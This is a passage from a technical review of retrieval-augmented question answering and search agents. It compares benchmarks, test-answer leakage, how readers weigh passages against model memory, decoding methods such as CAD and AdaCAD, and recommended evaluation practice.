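Liu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, give more weight to what agents find. They ran six agents on all 830 BrowseComp-Plus questions with the same tools. Accuracy ranged from 38.0% for gpt-oss-120b to 74.1% for GLM 5.1. It had a correlation of 0.99 with the share of supporting documents each agent found in its first 25 searches, though over only six agents. More searching didn't help, as GLM 5.1 typically made 14 searches per question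 and gpt-oss-120b made 33. On the same question, agents that found the gold documents usually answered correctly, and agents that missed them almost never did.

If these agents mostly answered from memory, they would often have been right without the documents, but Liu and colleagues ran no closed-book test to check this. As a rough comparison, GLM 5.1 solved 23.3% of the questions closed-book in *LiveBrowseComp*, even with four attempts, so memory alone could account for less than a third of its 74.1%. The prior may still have helped, since an agent that suspects the right answer can find its documents more easily.

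They also sorted the errors by whether the agent had found a gold document. In five of the six agents, between 51.6% and 64.1% of errors came from runs that never found one. In the sixth, Kimi K2.6, 52.0% of errors came from runs that did. Kimi was about as accurate as DeepSeek V4 Pro, but better queries would help DeepSeek more, while Kimi has more to gain from better use of the documents it finds.

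### Questions about the last 90 days

*LiveBrowseComp* tests how well agents search without help from memory. It contains 335 new questions, each of which depends on an obscure fact published in the previous 90 days and taken from sources such as film, sports and earthquake databases. The answer to one question is the title of an eight-minute film from March 2026, and the clues include a production company named after a budgeting method from the 1970s. Checkers discarded a question if they could find all its recent facts in older sources, or if any of three people solved it within 30 minutes.

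No model scored above 2% closed-book. With search, the 11 models scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. The table gives average accuracy over four attempts for six of the models.

| Model | BrowseComp | LiveBrowseComp | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3% | 41.5% | −35.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1% | 43.2% | −28.9 |
| GLM 5.1 | 68.0% | 33.9% | −34.1 |
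| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 61.4% | 38.3% | −23.1 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4% | 28.0% | −32.4 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 51.4% | 37.6% | −13.8 |

The two sets were about equally hard for people. A separate group, who had to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up, solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones. The researchers therefore attribute the models' drop in performance to the loss of help from memory.

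That probably explains much of the fall, but the models' closed-book scores don't predict its size very well. MiniMax M2.5 correctly answered almost twice as many BrowseComp-Plus questions without searching as GLM 5.1 did, but lost slightly fewer points. New and obscure pages may also be harder to find with the one commercial search service the agents used. The researchers acknowledge that another search index could give different results.

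As of December 2026, no one seems to have published LiveBrowseComp scores or a blocked-index test for the leading models released since May. These models may have trained on text from the spring of 2026, so anyone testing them would have to run the closed-book test first.

### Broad knowledge, memorised questions and leaked answers

An agent can score well on an old benchmark without much skill at searching, for three different reasons. Each calls for its own test.

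| What raises the score | How to test for it |
|---|---|
| Training covered the facts | See whether the closed-book score stays high on newly written questions about the same facts |
| Training included the test questions and answers | See whether the closed-book score drops on those new questions |
| The agent finds the test answers online during the run | Block the pages that contain them and run the same questions again |

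LiveBrowseComp's questions had none of the three problems when they were new, so the drop in scores from BrowseComp to LiveBrowseComp doesn't show how much each problem contributed. The blocked-index test rules out leaks, because its agents searched a closed collection.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, measured leaks on six sets of medical questions. They distinguish search results that merely point to a site hosting test questions, pages that contain the question without its answer, and pages that contain both. Only pages with the answer consistently helped. The agent Tongyi DeepResearch opened such a page for 507 of 2,089 questions from MedMCQA, a set drawn from Indian medical entrance exams. Its tentative answers were right 19% of the time when it met the leaked answer and 79% of the time one turn later. (The first figure is low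 partly because a turn without a tentative answer counted as wrong.)

The reported inflation of scores by up to 4% from contamination comes from 149 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level problems. It matches the difference between the agent's accuracy on all 149 questions (24.8%) and on those for which no search result pointed to a suspicious site (20.8%). These two sets contain different questions, so they may differ in difficulty. The agent opened a page with the answer for only three of the 149 questions, which could add two points at most. On MedMCQA, leaving out the 507 leaked questions lowers accuracy from 87.3% to about 85%, but those questions may also differ in difficulty from the rest. Running the same questions with the leaking pages blocked would give a better estimate.

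Frequent leaks don't always raise scores much. Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a set based on US medical licensing exams. It scored 99% with search and 97% without. These scores don't show whether it had learned enough medicine to answer without help or had memorised the questions, which have been public for years.

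### Correcting a wrong first guess

A prior does the most harm when it is wrong and the agent sticks to it despite good evidence. In their main experiment, Pagadala and colleagues took questions that a model had answered wrongly closed-book and put the wrong answer back into the conversation. They presented it either as the model's own earlier statement ("The answer is c") or as the claim of a user who was certain and asked for confirmation. They then gave the model passages that contained the right answer, so it did not need to search. The table shows the share of correct replies.

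| Model | No earlier guess | Model's own confident answer | User insists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 96.5% | 95.4% | 94.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 94.9% | 92.9% | 82.4% |
| Qwen3.5 | 93.7% | 93.7% | 90.2% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 73.2% | 57.2% | 40.3% |

Each row used the same passages, so the fall comes from the earlier guess. Three of the models almost always dropped their own wrong answer once they had the evidence, but Nemotron repeated its wrong answer in 27.5% of replies, and in 49.1% when the user insisted. When gpt-oss gave up a correct answer under pressure, it declined to answer more often than it agreed with the user.

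Results were much worse when the agents had to find the evidence themselves. On the 100 search questions, a wrong guess raised the share of runs that ended in that answer from 2% to 10% for Qwen3.5 and from 3% to 21% for Nemotron. Of the ten Qwen3.5 runs that adopted the wrong guess, eight had the gold page in their search results, but only three opened it.

Even when the guess was correct, Qwen3.5 gave the right answer in only 46% of runs and Nemotron in 34%, although the answer was already in the conversation and the supporting documents were in the collection. Some of these failures may be runs that ended without a readable answer, which counted as wrong. But the result fits the blocked-index test, where agents also failed to give answers that they could produce without searching.

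Two further interventions, on about 25 questions per agent, show where the agents fail. The first placed the gold page at the top of the first search results, so the agents always saw it listed, but they opened a page with the decisive passage in only 36% to 46% of runs. The second put that passage directly into the prompt, which raised accuracy by 51.0 points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 for Nemotron, compared with a neutral passage. With the passage in its prompt, Nemotron still searched to its limit and returned no answer in 19 of 51 runs. It was right in 21 of the 26 runs where it gave a readable answer.

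### Right answers that the model never checked

An agent can also skip a check and be right by luck. Bronder (2026), in *Why Didn't It Check?*, studied this with small artificial tables instead of web search. Each table lists five candidates, and the model has to decide whether exactly one meets the conditions. One decisive field reads "NOT_SUPPLIED". The prompt explains that this means unknown, not false, and offers a single lookup that would fill the gap. Every table has two versions that look identical to the model, and the missing value makes the obvious candidate right in one and wrong in the other.

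In 64 such cases, Qwen3-32B gave 21 definite answers without the evidence they required. Eleven were right by accident and ten were wrong. It was therefore right in 54 cases (84%), but had the evidence to justify its answer in only 43 (67%).

Bronder also built a program that detects these answers without knowing the right one. It tries every possible value for the missing field, and if the correct answer changes, it flags any definite answer given without the lookup as unsupported. The program then performed the lookup for the model in all 21 cases. The model corrected its ten wrong answers and kept the eleven that had been right by luck, now supported by evidence.

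A later experiment with 512 responses produced 33 unsupported answers. Evidence against the answer changed all 33, but an uninformative reply of the same length and format changed none. In the blocked-index test, by contrast, agents dropped many correct guesses when their searches returned nothing. One empty reply may be less likely to make an agent drop its guess than a long run of failed searches.

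The rate of such guesses was 33% in the first experiment and about 6% in the later one, and Gemma 4 performed the lookup in all 512 of its runs. The detection program depends on a short list of possible values, which an open web search doesn't provide. For open web searches, a tester has to read the search log to see whether the agent ever received a supporting passage.

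## Building readers that weigh the evidence for each answer

A developer who finds that a reader relies on its prior has to decide how much reliance to allow. Many systems aim for strict grounding, where the reader answers only from its passages and otherwise declines. The alternative is to weigh the passages against the model's memory, since either can be wrong.

### How far to trust memory

Suppose the passage and the model's memory give different answers, exactly one of them is right, and the two sources make their errors independently. If memory is right with probability m and the passage with probability r, then

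P(passage is right) = r(1 − m) / [r(1 − m) + m(1 − r)]

If a reader's memory is right 70% of the time and disagrees with a passage from a collection that is 90% reliable, the formula gives a probability of 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07), or 0.79, that the passage is right, so the reader should follow it. If the collection is only 60% reliable, the probability falls to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.28), or 0.39, and the reader should keep its own answer.

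In practice, both sources can be wrong at once. If their wrong answers differ, these questions also count as disagreements, and memory is right in only 48% of the disagreements in the second case (0.28 out of 0.58). In *Don't Pick a Winner*, Pham and Tran (2026) work out when a reader should answer if a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses a point and abstaining scores zero. An answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of 2p − 1, so the reader should give its best answer only if p is above one half. When the sources disagree, it should therefore abstain in the second case but follow the passage in the first, where the passage is still right in 73% of the disagreements.

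The value of m should be specific to the question, because a model that is right 70% of the time overall may be almost always right about capitals and usually wrong about minor officials. The answer prior is a natural estimate of m, but only if it is calibrated, meaning that answers with a prior of 0.7 are right about 70% of the time. It is also doubtful that the model and the retriever are independent, because the model may have learned from the same web pages that the retriever returns. If it did, agreement between them is weaker confirmation than it seems.

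Fasolino's test, described earlier, illustrates how strict grounding can hurt performance. When told to use only its passages, the reader scored about six points lower than it did closed-book, and it abstained whenever the passages were irrelevant. With ordinary retrieved passages, it missed eight questions that it had answered correctly closed-book, and the retriever had failed to find the evidence for all eight. For example, it answered correctly without passages that Colin Kaepernick had played for the San Francisco 49ers, but with them it replied that it had too little information.

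Strict grounding also left the reader vulnerable to false passages. When Fasolino altered facts in all three passages, the reader lost 72% of the answers it had gotten right with the originals. There were only 105 of these altered runs, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 52% to 92%. The reader abstained in 62.9% of them and repeated a false value in 15.2%, sometimes doing both in the same reply.

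Those questions were about famous people and places, which models remember well. Pham and Tran also tested their model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, on questions about housing statutes, and it got 60% of them wrong when answering from memory. An ordinary reader scored 11.4 on this test (the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones), and a system that weighed the text against memory scored 2.0. Neither score includes the other benefit of grounding, which is that the user can check the answer.

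### Pushing the answer towards the passages

One way to reduce the influence of the prior is to change how the model turns probabilities into an answer, with no further training. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, introduced context-aware decoding (CAD), which gives each answer the score

score(a) = p(a|q,D) × [p(a|q,D) / p(a|q)]^α

and then rescales the scores so that they add up to one. The bracket is the factor by which the passages changed the answer's probability. Taking logarithms gives

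log score(a) = log p(a|q) + (1 + α) × log ratio

CAD keeps the prior but counts the effect of the passages 1 + α times. With α = 0, it is ordinary decoding. It works token by token, so the model has to process each step twice, once with the passages and once without.

Here is the invented example from the first section again, with each answer treated as a single token and all other answers as one.

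| Answer | Without passages | With passages | CAD, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.29 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.71 |
| All others | 0.35 | 0.04 | less than 0.01 |

Ordinary decoding returns A, although the passages favoured B. CAD returns B once α exceeds about 0.46.

Shi and colleagues tested CAD on Natural Questions and on NQ-Swap, a version in which the passages contain a substitute answer that the reader is supposed to report. With α = 1, the exact match of LLaMA-30B rose from 9.6% to 37.7% on NQ-Swap and from 23.8% to 34.0% on Natural Questions. FLAN-T5 with 11 billion parameters, which had already been trained on Natural Questions, gained 4.1 points on NQ-Swap and lost 3.0 on the original dataset.

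The formula amplifies everything that raises an answer's probability, including surface cues. As the first section described, a word's probability can increase 100-fold just because the word appears in the prompt. Suppose this raises an irrelevant word from 0.0001 to 0.01. With α = 1, the word's score before rescaling is 0.01 × 100 = 1, which is higher than A's score of 0.66 × 1.1 = 0.73.

Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2024), in *AdaCAD*, found that CAD often does harm when the passages and memory agree, because it changes the probabilities about as much as when they conflict. They replaced the fixed α with one that the method calculates at each token, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's predictions without the passages (P) and with them (Q):

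α = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M is the average of P and Q

KL(P‖M) is the average of log₂(P/M) over the possible tokens, weighted by P. The divergence is 0 if the two sets of predictions are identical and 1 if they have no token in common. In the example it is about 0.17, which is too small for B to overtake A.

The table shows exact match for Llama 3 8B. Natural Questions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA come with gold passages and PopQA with retrieved ones. The questions in the last dataset are about tables.

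| Dataset | Ordinary decoding | CAD | AdaCAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 44.6% | 36.0% | 45.5% |
| NQ-Swap | 47.8% | 77.9% | 62.3% |
| TriviaQA | 85.7% | 40.2% | 82.5% |
| PopQA | 80.5% | 74.3% | 81.3% |
| HotpotQA | 51.4% | 39.5% | 50.5% |
| TabMWP | 52.2% | 26.6% | 53.0% |
| Average | 60.4% | 49.1% | 62.5% |

AdaCAD avoids most of CAD's losses, but its advantage over ordinary decoding comes entirely from NQ-Swap, where following a false passage counts as correct. On the other five datasets, it averages 0.3 points lower than ordinary decoding.

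### When the passages are wrong

Pham and Tran built a benchmark, GRACE, to test what such methods do when the text is wrong and the score depends on the real answer. Each question comes with four versions of a context made up of facts from Wikidata, a public database. One version is intact, one leaves out a fact needed for the answer, one replaces that fact with a false one, and one includes both the true and the false fact. The question and the model's closed-book answer stay the same, so differences in the score come from the context.

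With intact contexts, AdaCAD scored highest of all the methods tested on Llama 3.1 8B, with 66.8 against 55.7 for an ordinary reader. In 267 cases where the model knew the answer closed-book and the context was wrong, the ordinary reader gave a wrong answer 19.9% of the time, CAD 47.9% and AdaCAD 69.7%. All three were right in only 11% to 13% of these cases, so the ordinary reader did less harm because it mostly abstained, not because it recovered what the model knew.

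The explanation Pham and Tran give is that the divergence is symmetric, since exchanging P and Q leaves it unchanged. A right memory with a wrong passage can therefore produce the same α as a wrong memory with a right passage. Their measurements support this. AdaCAD's weight was higher for a false context than for the intact version of the same question, by 0.069 on average, so it did detect conflicts. But among false contexts it was 0.375 when the model knew the answer and 0.367 when it didn't. (These figures cover the roughly half of cases in which the output began with a name.)

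This doesn't fully explain why AdaCAD did worse than CAD. CAD's usual weights, 0.5 and 1, are larger than 0.37, so CAD should have pushed the model further towards the false context. AdaCAD's prompt ended with "Answer:", which may have discouraged abstaining. Testing an ordinary reader with the same prompt would show how much of the 70% comes from the prompt.

### Setting the reliability of the passages

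A method whose behaviour doesn't depend on how reliable the passages are has a predictable overall score. If a share f of the contexts is right, the score is

S(f) = f × S(right contexts) + (1 − f) × S(wrong contexts)

The ordinary Llama reader scored 55.7 on intact contexts and −19.1 on false ones, so it would score 18.3 on an even mix. If fewer than about a quarter of the contexts were intact, it would do better by never answering. Pham and Tran prove that no such fixed rule can be best for every fraction f of intact contexts, unless the same decisions are optimal for all of them.

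Their own system therefore takes the expected share of right contexts, π, as a setting:

1. The model writes down what it knows about the facts in the context, six times. Statements that recur are more likely to be true.
2. A small trained network estimates the probability that each statement is true.
3. The reader receives the context and these statements, with wording that reflects their probabilities. It reports separately what the context says, what the model knows and what it concludes.
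4. A classifier gives each candidate answer a probability. The system adjusts this for π and answers only if the best candidate is above one half.

The adjustment multiplies the odds of every answer that came from the context:

new odds = old odds × [π / (1 − π)] / [π₀ / (1 − π₀)]

Here π₀ is the share of intact contexts in the classifier's training data, 0.25. If an answer from the context has a probability of 0.40 and the user sets π to 0.5, the answer's odds triple and its probability rises to 0.67. The system would then give an answer it would otherwise have withheld.

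On GRACE with π = 0.25, the system scored 45.3 with Qwen and 35.0 with Llama, versus 29.4 and 27.5 for the best alternatives. Pham and Tran also mixed intact and false contexts in different proportions and set π to the true share. When half the contexts were right, the system beat the best fixed method for that mixture by 21.3 points with Qwen and 4.4 with Llama. The advantage disappeared as the share of right contexts approached 100%, where following the context is already the best policy.

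These results come from the data they used to develop the system. On ClashEval, Wu and colleagues' set of altered documents, the system with Llama scored −29.1, which was 21.3 points better than AdaCAD. But a method that ignored the documents scored −9.5, because 89% of the documents were false and the method abstained on most questions. The classifier's probabilities were also too high on ClashEval, averaging 0.49 when only 18% of the answers were right.

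The user also has to know π. They could estimate it by checking a sample of retrieved passages by hand, but reliability varies between topics, so a single value will be wrong for some of them.

### The recall-then-verify system

Decoding methods still make all the possible answers compete for one output. For questions with several right answers, Shao and Huang instead built a system that judges each candidate separately. It was their response to finding that a reader's omission of one answer could depend on passages about another. It works in five steps:

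1. The retriever finds 100 passages.
2. A recaller reads each passage on its own and lists possible answers, or outputs "irrelevant".
3. For each candidate, the system ranks the 100 passages again. Those that contain the candidate come first, and within each group the order depends on their similarity to the question and candidate together. It keeps the top ten.
4. A verifier reads the question, the candidate and these ten passages, and predicts the word "right" or "wrong".
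5. The system returns every candidate whose score exceeds a threshold τ.

The recaller and verifier both start from T5-3b, the model behind the rerank-then-read system they compared it with. The verifier is a fusion-in-decoder model, and its score uses only the two possible outputs:

score = exp(z_right) / [exp(z_right) + exp(z_wrong)]

where z is the model's raw score, before the softmax, for each word. They chose τ = 0.5 for AmbigQA by trying several values on the development set.

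For *You Don't Know Jack*, the recaller might propose 1995, 2010, 2012 and several wrong dates. Each date then gets its own ten passages instead of sharing ten with the others.

The recaller is meant to find as many of the correct answers as possible. On AmbigQA's development set, it proposed an average of 28.7 candidates per question. These included 72.6% of the gold answers, but only 6.3% of the candidates were right. When the recaller was trained to be more selective, its best F1 without the verifier was 41.1%, so the verifier was still needed.

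With the verifier, F1 was 52.1%, against 48.5% for the leading rerank-then-read system. On questions with several answers, the scores were 41.6% and 37.6%. The overall lead was 2.7 points instead of 3.6 on the test set, which is a fairer comparison because Shao and Huang did not tune the threshold on it.

The system also found 2,046 gold answers on the development set, 31.7% more than the paper's own rerank-then-read reader. That reader used the oracle reranker, so selecting ten shared passages better was probably not enough to close the gap.

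### Separate scores and the verifier's prior

The scores for 1995 and 2012 don't have to add up to one, so the verifier can accept both. It also can't stop after the first answer, because it doesn't write a list. The candidates can still interact, because when one occurs in fewer than ten passages, other passages fill the remaining places and may contain a different gold answer.

This interaction appears fairly weak. When Shao and Huang removed other answers' passages, the verifier's score rose above 0.5 for 13.0% of the gold candidates it had missed and fell below 0.5 for 3.4% of those it had accepted. Both figures probably overstate the interaction, since they reflect the most effective of several removals.

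Judging candidates separately does not remove the verifier's own prior. By Bayes' rule, its odds for a candidate a with evidence E are, if it combines information correctly,

odds(right | q, a, E) = odds(right | q, a) × P(E | q, a, right) / P(E | q, a, wrong)

The first term is how plausible the candidate is before the verifier reads any passage. Suppose a verifier scores each date separately, starting with odds of 4 to 1 for 1995 and 1 to 4 for 2012, and each date has evidence that triples its odds. The scores are then 12/13, or 0.92, for 1995 and 0.75/1.75, or 0.43, for 2012. With a threshold of 0.5, the verifier accepts 1995 and rejects 2012, even though the evidence for each is equally strong.

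The verifier could easily have learned such a prior, since it started from a pretrained language model and trained on Natural Questions before AmbigQA. Shao and Huang did not measure its scores without passages. A simple test would be to score each candidate with ten unrelated passages, then with its real evidence, and compare the two scores. Using the change in log odds instead of the final score would reduce the prior's influence, but it would also discard any correct information the model had learned.

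The error analysis mentioned earlier is compatible with this explanation, because 19 of the 25 rejected gold answers had clear evidence in their passages. For example, the verifier rejected 162 as the most points scored in an NBA game, although a passage reported a 162–99 win. More than half of these 19 answers scored between 0.2 and 0.5, so they were close to acceptance. For answers that scored below 0.2, removing other answers' passages raised the score by at most 0.04 on average, which makes competition an unlikely cause. Shao and Huang suspect instead that AmbigQA's incomplete answer lists trained the verifier to reject candidates that had good evidence. A low prior could have the same effect, and the analysis doesn't distinguish between the two.

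### What separate verification costs

Reading ten passages for each of almost 29 candidates takes a lot of computation. The table shows the time per question on a single V100, a data-centre graphics processor from 2017.

| System | Candidates | Passages per candidate | Seconds per question | F1, all questions | F1, several answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 28.7 | 10 | 9.73 | 52.1% | 41.6% |
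| Fewer passages | 28.7 | 5 | 7.31 | 51.9% | 40.5% |
| Smaller recaller | 48.4 | 10 | 9.44 | 50.8% | 40.8% |
| Smaller, more selective recaller | 16.0 | 5 | 1.88 | 50.7% | 38.2% |
| Rerank-then-read | – | 10, shared | 1.51 (estimate) | 48.5% | 37.6% |

The full system takes about six times as long as rerank-then-read, with the time split almost evenly between the recaller and the verifier. Shrinking only the recaller saves little time because a smaller recaller proposes more candidates for the verifier to check. The fastest version takes only slightly longer than rerank-then-read and still scores 2.2 points higher overall. But on questions with several answers, which motivated the design, its lead is only 0.6 points, so it loses most of the full system's benefit there.

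### Comparing candidates from several searches

Search agents raise a similar problem, because several runs on the same question may end in different answers, each with its own evidence. *STEC* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) organises this evidence by candidate answer before choosing one. It runs the search agent Search-R1 eight times and groups the runs by final answer, ignoring differences in case, punctuation and articles. A language model then condenses each group into a short record of the supporting evidence, the evidence against the answer, the chain of reasoning and the number of runs. The model compares these records and selects one of the existing answers.

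Unlike Shao and Huang's verifier, this one deliberately makes the candidates compete. This design suits questions with one right answer, but it would have to change for a question like the one about *You Don't Know Jack*.

With Qwen2.5-7B, average exact match on four sets of multi-hop questions rose from 30.1% for Search-R1 to 34.7%. The verifier reached 33.9% when it compared the eight raw search logs instead of condensed evidence, so condensing accounts for only 0.8 of the 4.6 points gained. About half of that 0.8 comes from a difference of two questions on Bamboogle, which has only 125. Li and colleagues don't report results for a simple vote among the eight runs, which would show how much the verifier contributes.

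Condensing helped smaller models more. It raised the average for an instruction-tuned model with 3 billion parameters from 20.7% to 27.8%, with gains on all four datasets. A small model probably has more trouble finding the relevant facts in eight long logs.

The design doesn't prevent a shared prior from influencing the result. All eight runs use the same model, so most of them may start from the same wrong guess. STEC also builds each candidate's record only from the runs that chose it. If a run that chose one answer found a page ruling out a second, the second answer's record won't include that page. A possible remedy is to gather evidence for each candidate from all the runs, as Shao and Huang do from all 100 passages.

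### Training on edited passages

A developer who can retrain the reader can change what it learns to rely on. Neeman and colleagues trained T5 models to give two answers at once, one from the passage and one from memory. They made four kinds of training example from Natural Questions. The table shows each kind for a question about which country borders both Belarus and Romania.

| Passage | Answer from the passage | Answer from memory |
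|---|---|---|
| Original, about Ukraine's borders | Ukraine | Ukraine |
| Edited, with "Brazil" in place of "Ukraine" | Brazil | Ukraine |
| Empty | unanswerable | Ukraine |
| Random | unanswerable | Ukraine |

In the edited example, the prior alone no longer leads to the right output for the passage, so the reader can lower its loss only by using the text.

An 11-billion-parameter reader trained only on original passages gave the passage's answer for 66.8% of edited test passages. Adding edited, empty and random passages to the training data raised this to 84.9%, while accuracy on original passages fell from 79.3% to 78.1%. The edited examples also helped the reader recognise irrelevant text. It correctly declined to answer from 99.5% of random passages, compared with 35.6% for a reader trained with empty and random passages but no edited ones.

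A version of the reader that gave only the passage's answer followed the text equally well (85.0%), so producing two answers was not what made the reader follow the text. The second answer is useful for showing the user that the sources disagree. When a passage was edited to name the actor Freddie Highmore as the first person on the moon, the reader gave his name as the passage's answer and Neil Armstrong as its own. But the two answers were identical for 18.5% of edited passages.

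The answers from memory also depended partly on the passage. They were right for 31.1% of questions with an empty passage and 44.7% with an edited passage that no longer contained the right answer, so the rest of the passage must have given hints. For questions whose answers were not the answer to any training question, these figures fell to 7.4% and 12.7%, so much of what was answered from memory had been learned in the question-answering training itself.

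The method covers only answers that are names or similar entities, and Neeman and colleagues tested it only with gold passages. It also trains the reader to report whatever answer the passage contains, so someone still has to decide which of the two answers to believe.

### Detecting conflicts inside the model

*Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) introduces ProbeRAG, which looks for conflicts in a model's internal states. GPT-4o first splits the retrieved text into single statements, and the system keeps those most similar to the question. A small classifier, or probe, then examines the model's internal state for each statement and predicts whether it contradicts what the model has learned. The probe trains on pairs of true and altered facts. Special markers flag the conflicting statements, and further training makes the model pay more attention to them:

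loss = (1 − λ) × ordinary loss + λ × average of (1 − attention to flagged words)

Performance was best with λ between 0.1 and 0.3. Higher values increased attention to the flagged text but lowered accuracy, so attention alone is a poor target.

The full system raised Llama 3.1 8B's exact match score from 49.0% to 91.7% on single-step questions from ConFiQA, a set of questions with altered passages. Without the probe, the trained system still scored 86.4%, so the training probably accounts for most of the gain. The probe mattered more on FaithEval, another conflict benchmark, where the system scored 64.4% with the probe and 47.6% without it, below the original model's 53.1%. The probe itself was 97.3% accurate on the type of data it was trained on and between 82% and 88% accurate on the three question-answering benchmarks.

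In the same experiments, context-aware decoding (CAD) lowered Llama's score on these ConFiQA questions from 49.0% to 38.1%, and AdaCAD left it almost unchanged at 48.1%. The large gains on NQ-Swap evidently depend on the model and the test.

ProbeRAG resolves every conflict it detects in favour of the passage, which raises its scores on its conflict benchmarks. High scores there therefore don't show that it can weigh evidence, and it would probably do poorly on GRACE's false contexts. The probe could be more useful for triggering a second search or a careful comparison of the sources.

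### Readers that must explain the question

*Generative Question Answering* (Lewis and Fan, 2019) changed the training task. As explained in the section on training, a reader learns little more from an example once a cue has made the answer likely. For instance, one SQuAD question asks which Bond producer would not confirm that a film had been changed to accommodate Mexican authorities. The passage names only one producer, so a reader can answer without using anything in the question after "producer".

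Lewis and Fan's reader also has to predict the question from the answer. With c for the passage and qₜ for the t-th word of the question, its loss is

loss = −log p(a|c) − Σₜ log p(qₜ | a, c, q₁…qₜ₋₁)

To answer a question q about a passage c, the reader chooses the answer a with the highest p(a|c) × p(q|a,c). The first term measures how likely the answer is given the passage alone. The second penalizes the reader for every question word it fails to predict. Even when the answer is obvious, the reader therefore has to learn how "would not confirm" in the question relates to the passage's statement that the producer denied the claim.

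They tested this by training on sets of about 1,000 SQuAD questions whose passages had only one number, date or person, depending on the set. The test passages had several of the same type. The table gives F1 scores.

| Reader | Numbers | Dates | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 42.1% | 43.8% | 37.3% |
| QANet | 40.6% | 47.8% | 38.6% |
| Lewis and Fan, p(a∣c) only | 45.5% | 43.9% | 38.8% |
| Lewis and Fan, full reader | 67.6% | 72.5% | 61.9% |

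The two conventional readers, BiDAF and QANet, did about as well as a model that never received the question. The full reader scored more than 20 points higher on each set, although its training examples were equally easy.

The advantage was much smaller on less extreme tests. Two versions of SQuAD add a misleading sentence to each passage, chosen in different ways. The reader scored 47.3% on one and 57.8% on the other, compared with 46.6% and 56.0% for the best earlier models. On ordinary SQuAD, it scored 83.9%, below the 86.6% scored by the best single model at the time.

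It is also slow, because it has to calculate the probability of the whole question for each of up to 250 candidate answers. With only ten candidates, F1 on the development set dropped from 83.7% to 61.4%. It also needed a final round of training that compared the right answer with wrong ones, which added 3.6 points.

Predicting the question may be a weaker safeguard for a large language model. A model that has learned in training who discovered the law of gravity can predict much of a question about gravity from the answer "Isaac Newton", without using the passage. Comparing p(q|a,c) with p(q|a) would show how much the passage contributes, as the log ratio does for answers.

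## Reporting evaluations of retrieval-augmented systems

Whether any of these designs is an improvement depends on what its developer claims. The developer may claim that the answers are correct, that the reader bases them on the retrieved passages, or that users can check them against a source. A system can do well on one of these and badly on the others, so a report should state at the start which claim it tests.

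| Claim | Measures that test it | Measures that don't |
|---|---|---|
| The answers are correct | Shares of correct answers, wrong answers and refusals | Support removal, citation checks |
| The reader uses its evidence | Support removal, counterfactual substitution | Accuracy, citation checks |
| Users can check the answers | Share of answers that the cited passage supports | Accuracy, support removal |

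### The order of work

The cheap steps come first, because their results show which questions are worth an expensive test.

1. Measure accuracy with the retrieved passages, and count wrong answers and refusals separately.
2. Ask the same questions closed-book, and keep both results for every question.
3. Measure evidence coverage, the share of questions for which the reader received enough to answer. If annotators have marked the supporting passages, complete-support recall does this.
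4. Split the accuracy by closed-book result and by coverage.
5. Remove the supporting passages or alter a fact in them, and run a control.
6. Have people check a random sample of the gold answers, coverage labels and automatic grades.

Evaluators need only the first and last steps to support a claim about correct answers, but they need all six to support one about the use of evidence. For a claim about checkable sources, they also need to compare the answers with the cited passages.

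Testers often add a run with the gold passages to show how far better retrieval could raise the score, but models can score higher than they do in that run. In *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence*, Astaraki, Arshi Saloot and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models chemistry questions that take up to four steps, after screening out those the models could answer from memory. The models scored up to 25.6 points higher when they searched step by step than when they received all the gold passages at once.

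### Splitting accuracy by memory and retrieval

Do, Taleka and colleagues (2026), in *IRB*, provide a good example of step 4. Their software writes test questions from Wikipedia sentences that cite a source, and the cited pages serve as the gold documents. They gave eight models 1,000 such questions, 200 of which contain a false premise, with five retrieved documents each. They then sorted the questions into four groups:

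- Redundant: the model was right closed-book, and the retriever found all the gold documents.
- Resilience: the model was right closed-book, but the retriever missed at least one gold document.
- Augmentation: the model was wrong closed-book, and the retriever found all the gold documents.
- Hopeless: the model was wrong closed-book, and the retriever missed at least one gold document.

The table gives the share of answers that were correct when the models had the retrieved documents. It covers six of the models and excludes questions with a false premise.

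| Model | Redundant | Resilience | Augmentation | Hopeless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 97.4% | 68.9% | 87.7% | 52.7% |
| GPT-5 | 96.9% | 87.9% | 84.4% | 53.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 94.7% | 90.0% | 86.7% | 54.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.3% | 82.1% | 87.0% | 45.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 93.7% | 68.2% | 82.7% | 41.9% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 88.5% | 77.8% | 82.3% | 40.2% |

The models score similarly in the Augmentation group, where retrieval supplies information they lack. They differ more in the Resilience group. When retrieval failed, GPT-4.1 missed 31% of the questions it had answered correctly closed-book, and gpt-oss-120b missed 10%. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) calls this share the parametric override rate and proposes reporting it alongside accuracy. Some of these misses may come from random variation between runs, which a second closed-book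 run would measure.

When retrieval failed, refusals rose sharply for all eight models that Do and colleagues tested, but wrong answers also rose for six of them. GPT-4.1 gave wrong answers to 22.4% of questions when retrieval succeeded and 31.0% when it failed. These results only partly support the paper's conclusion that leading models decline to answer when retrieval fails instead of making more mistakes.

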